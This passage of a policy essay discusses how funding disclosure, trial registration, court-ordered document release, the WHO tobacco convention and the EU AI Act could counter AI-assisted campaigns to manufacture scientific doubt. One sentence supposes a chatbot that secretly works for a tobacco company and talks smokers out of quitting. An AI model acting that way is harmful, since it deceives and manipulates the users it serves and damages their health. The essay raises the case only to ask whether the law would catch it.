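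However, this approach favours people who can argue well. A smoker who writes only that vaping helped him quit has told officials something true and relevant, and they should not ignore it just because he cites no sources. AI also makes it easy to produce hundreds of different technical objections, each of which takes an expert time to answer. Agencies can use AI to sort them, but somebody will still have to check that it hasn't discarded a good one.

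### Funding and registration

When people know who funded a study or a letter, they know when to ask what it has left out. The evidence that ordinary readers use this information is weak, since two of the three groups studied by van Antwerpen and colleagues largely ignored a critic's stated motive. Officials and journalists have more time to follow it up. If a company must disclose that it paid for a letter-writing tool, they can test the tool before reading the letters.

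Even careful researchers can leave funding out of their declaration of competing interests. In *Author Correction*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) added Meta, Facebook's parent company, to a declaration that had originally listed no competing interests, although the article's acknowledgements had named Meta. Facebook had published tips of the kind the study tested. Readers can now take this connection into account, though it doesn't make the results wrong, and the results didn't reflect well on such tips.

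Opponents of disclosure rules argue that naming donors exposes them to harassment. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists. Politicians can also use demands for disclosure to wear down scientists, as Barton did with Mann. A rule that covered only large payments for research or lobbying would exempt small donors and still cover most companies that run doubt campaigns.

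Trial registration works against biased production. Researchers announce a study in a public register before they know the result, so others can notice if they never publish it. With a register, everyone could see that the propagandist in Weatherall and colleagues' model had left about 550 of his 1,000 tiny studies unpublished. Registration also shows when researchers change their plans. Sehgal and colleagues, for example, had said they would exclude people who failed attention checks, but kept them in the main analysis and explained why.

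Major medical journals have required registration of clinical trials since 2005, but many animal studies of chemicals and population studies of disease don't have to be registered. Registration also can't stop selective sharing, because a campaign can pick from other people's registered and published results.

Registration restricts speech only if regulators or journals ignore work that isn't in the register. A strict rule could exclude useful older studies, or work by citizens who didn't know they had to register. Industry could use such a rule to create doubt, much as Philip Morris promoted its own standards for epidemiology. Regulators could instead give unregistered studies less weight where missing results are a real possibility.

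### The threat of exposure

Courts can force a company to release its internal documents, as they did with the tobacco companies. These documents can reveal what the company knew, which no analysis of its public statements can show. Forced disclosure might also deter other companies, but it usually comes late. A fine of $1 billion in 40 years is worth about $140 million today if a company discounts future costs by 5% a year. With a one-in-four chance of having to pay it, the expected cost is about $36 million, which may be less than a few months of delay would earn. The executives who make the decision will probably have retired before any fine is due.

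AI could make campaigns to manufacture doubt more or less likely to be exposed. A company's instructions to an LLM may reveal its purpose as plainly as the 1969 memo about doubt did, but the company can run a downloaded model on its own computers and delete the records. Requiring companies to keep the instructions they use for lobbying would preserve evidence for courts, and faster access to that evidence would deter companies more than larger fines imposed decades later.

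The threat of having their records released can also silence people who have done nothing wrong. The theft of the East Anglia emails showed why scientists need to be able to tell each other that a result looks weak without expecting the remark to appear in a newspaper. Courts can limit the harm by requiring evidence of deception before ordering a release and by protecting records unrelated to the deception.

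### Which laws reach AI-made doubt?

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Its guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary and to make those meetings public. The European Union has joined the convention, so the article gives the Commission a good reason to discount letters that it can trace to a company's tool. But the article binds governments rather than companies, and the United States has not ratified the convention. The article also covers only tobacco, so it would not help with the solvent.

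Tobacco companies object that the article shuts them out of decisions about their own business. The objection is stronger when it comes from their customers, who may sincerely want to keep a product that helped them stop smoking. Officials can respect both concerns by reading the customers' reasons without treating the number of letters a company organised as a measure of public opinion.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act applies to every industry. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that secretly worked for a tobacco company and talked smokers out of quitting might well break this rule, even if it used only true statements.

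Most AI-made doubt would be harder to prosecute. A tool that helps willing customers write to the Commission doesn't obviously deceive them, and a technical critique that persuades a regulator to wait may be accurate. Prosecutors would also have to show that the system distorted a decision and was likely to cause harm, which is difficult when the effect is a delay spread over thousands of people.

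Lawmakers could widen the ban to cover any AI-written material that misleads officials about a scientific question. But a government would then have to decide which criticism was misleading, and it could use that power against critics of a bad policy. A broad ban could also apply to a patients' group that used AI to list the real weaknesses of a drug trial. The current wording avoids much of that danger but doesn't cover most doubt campaigns.
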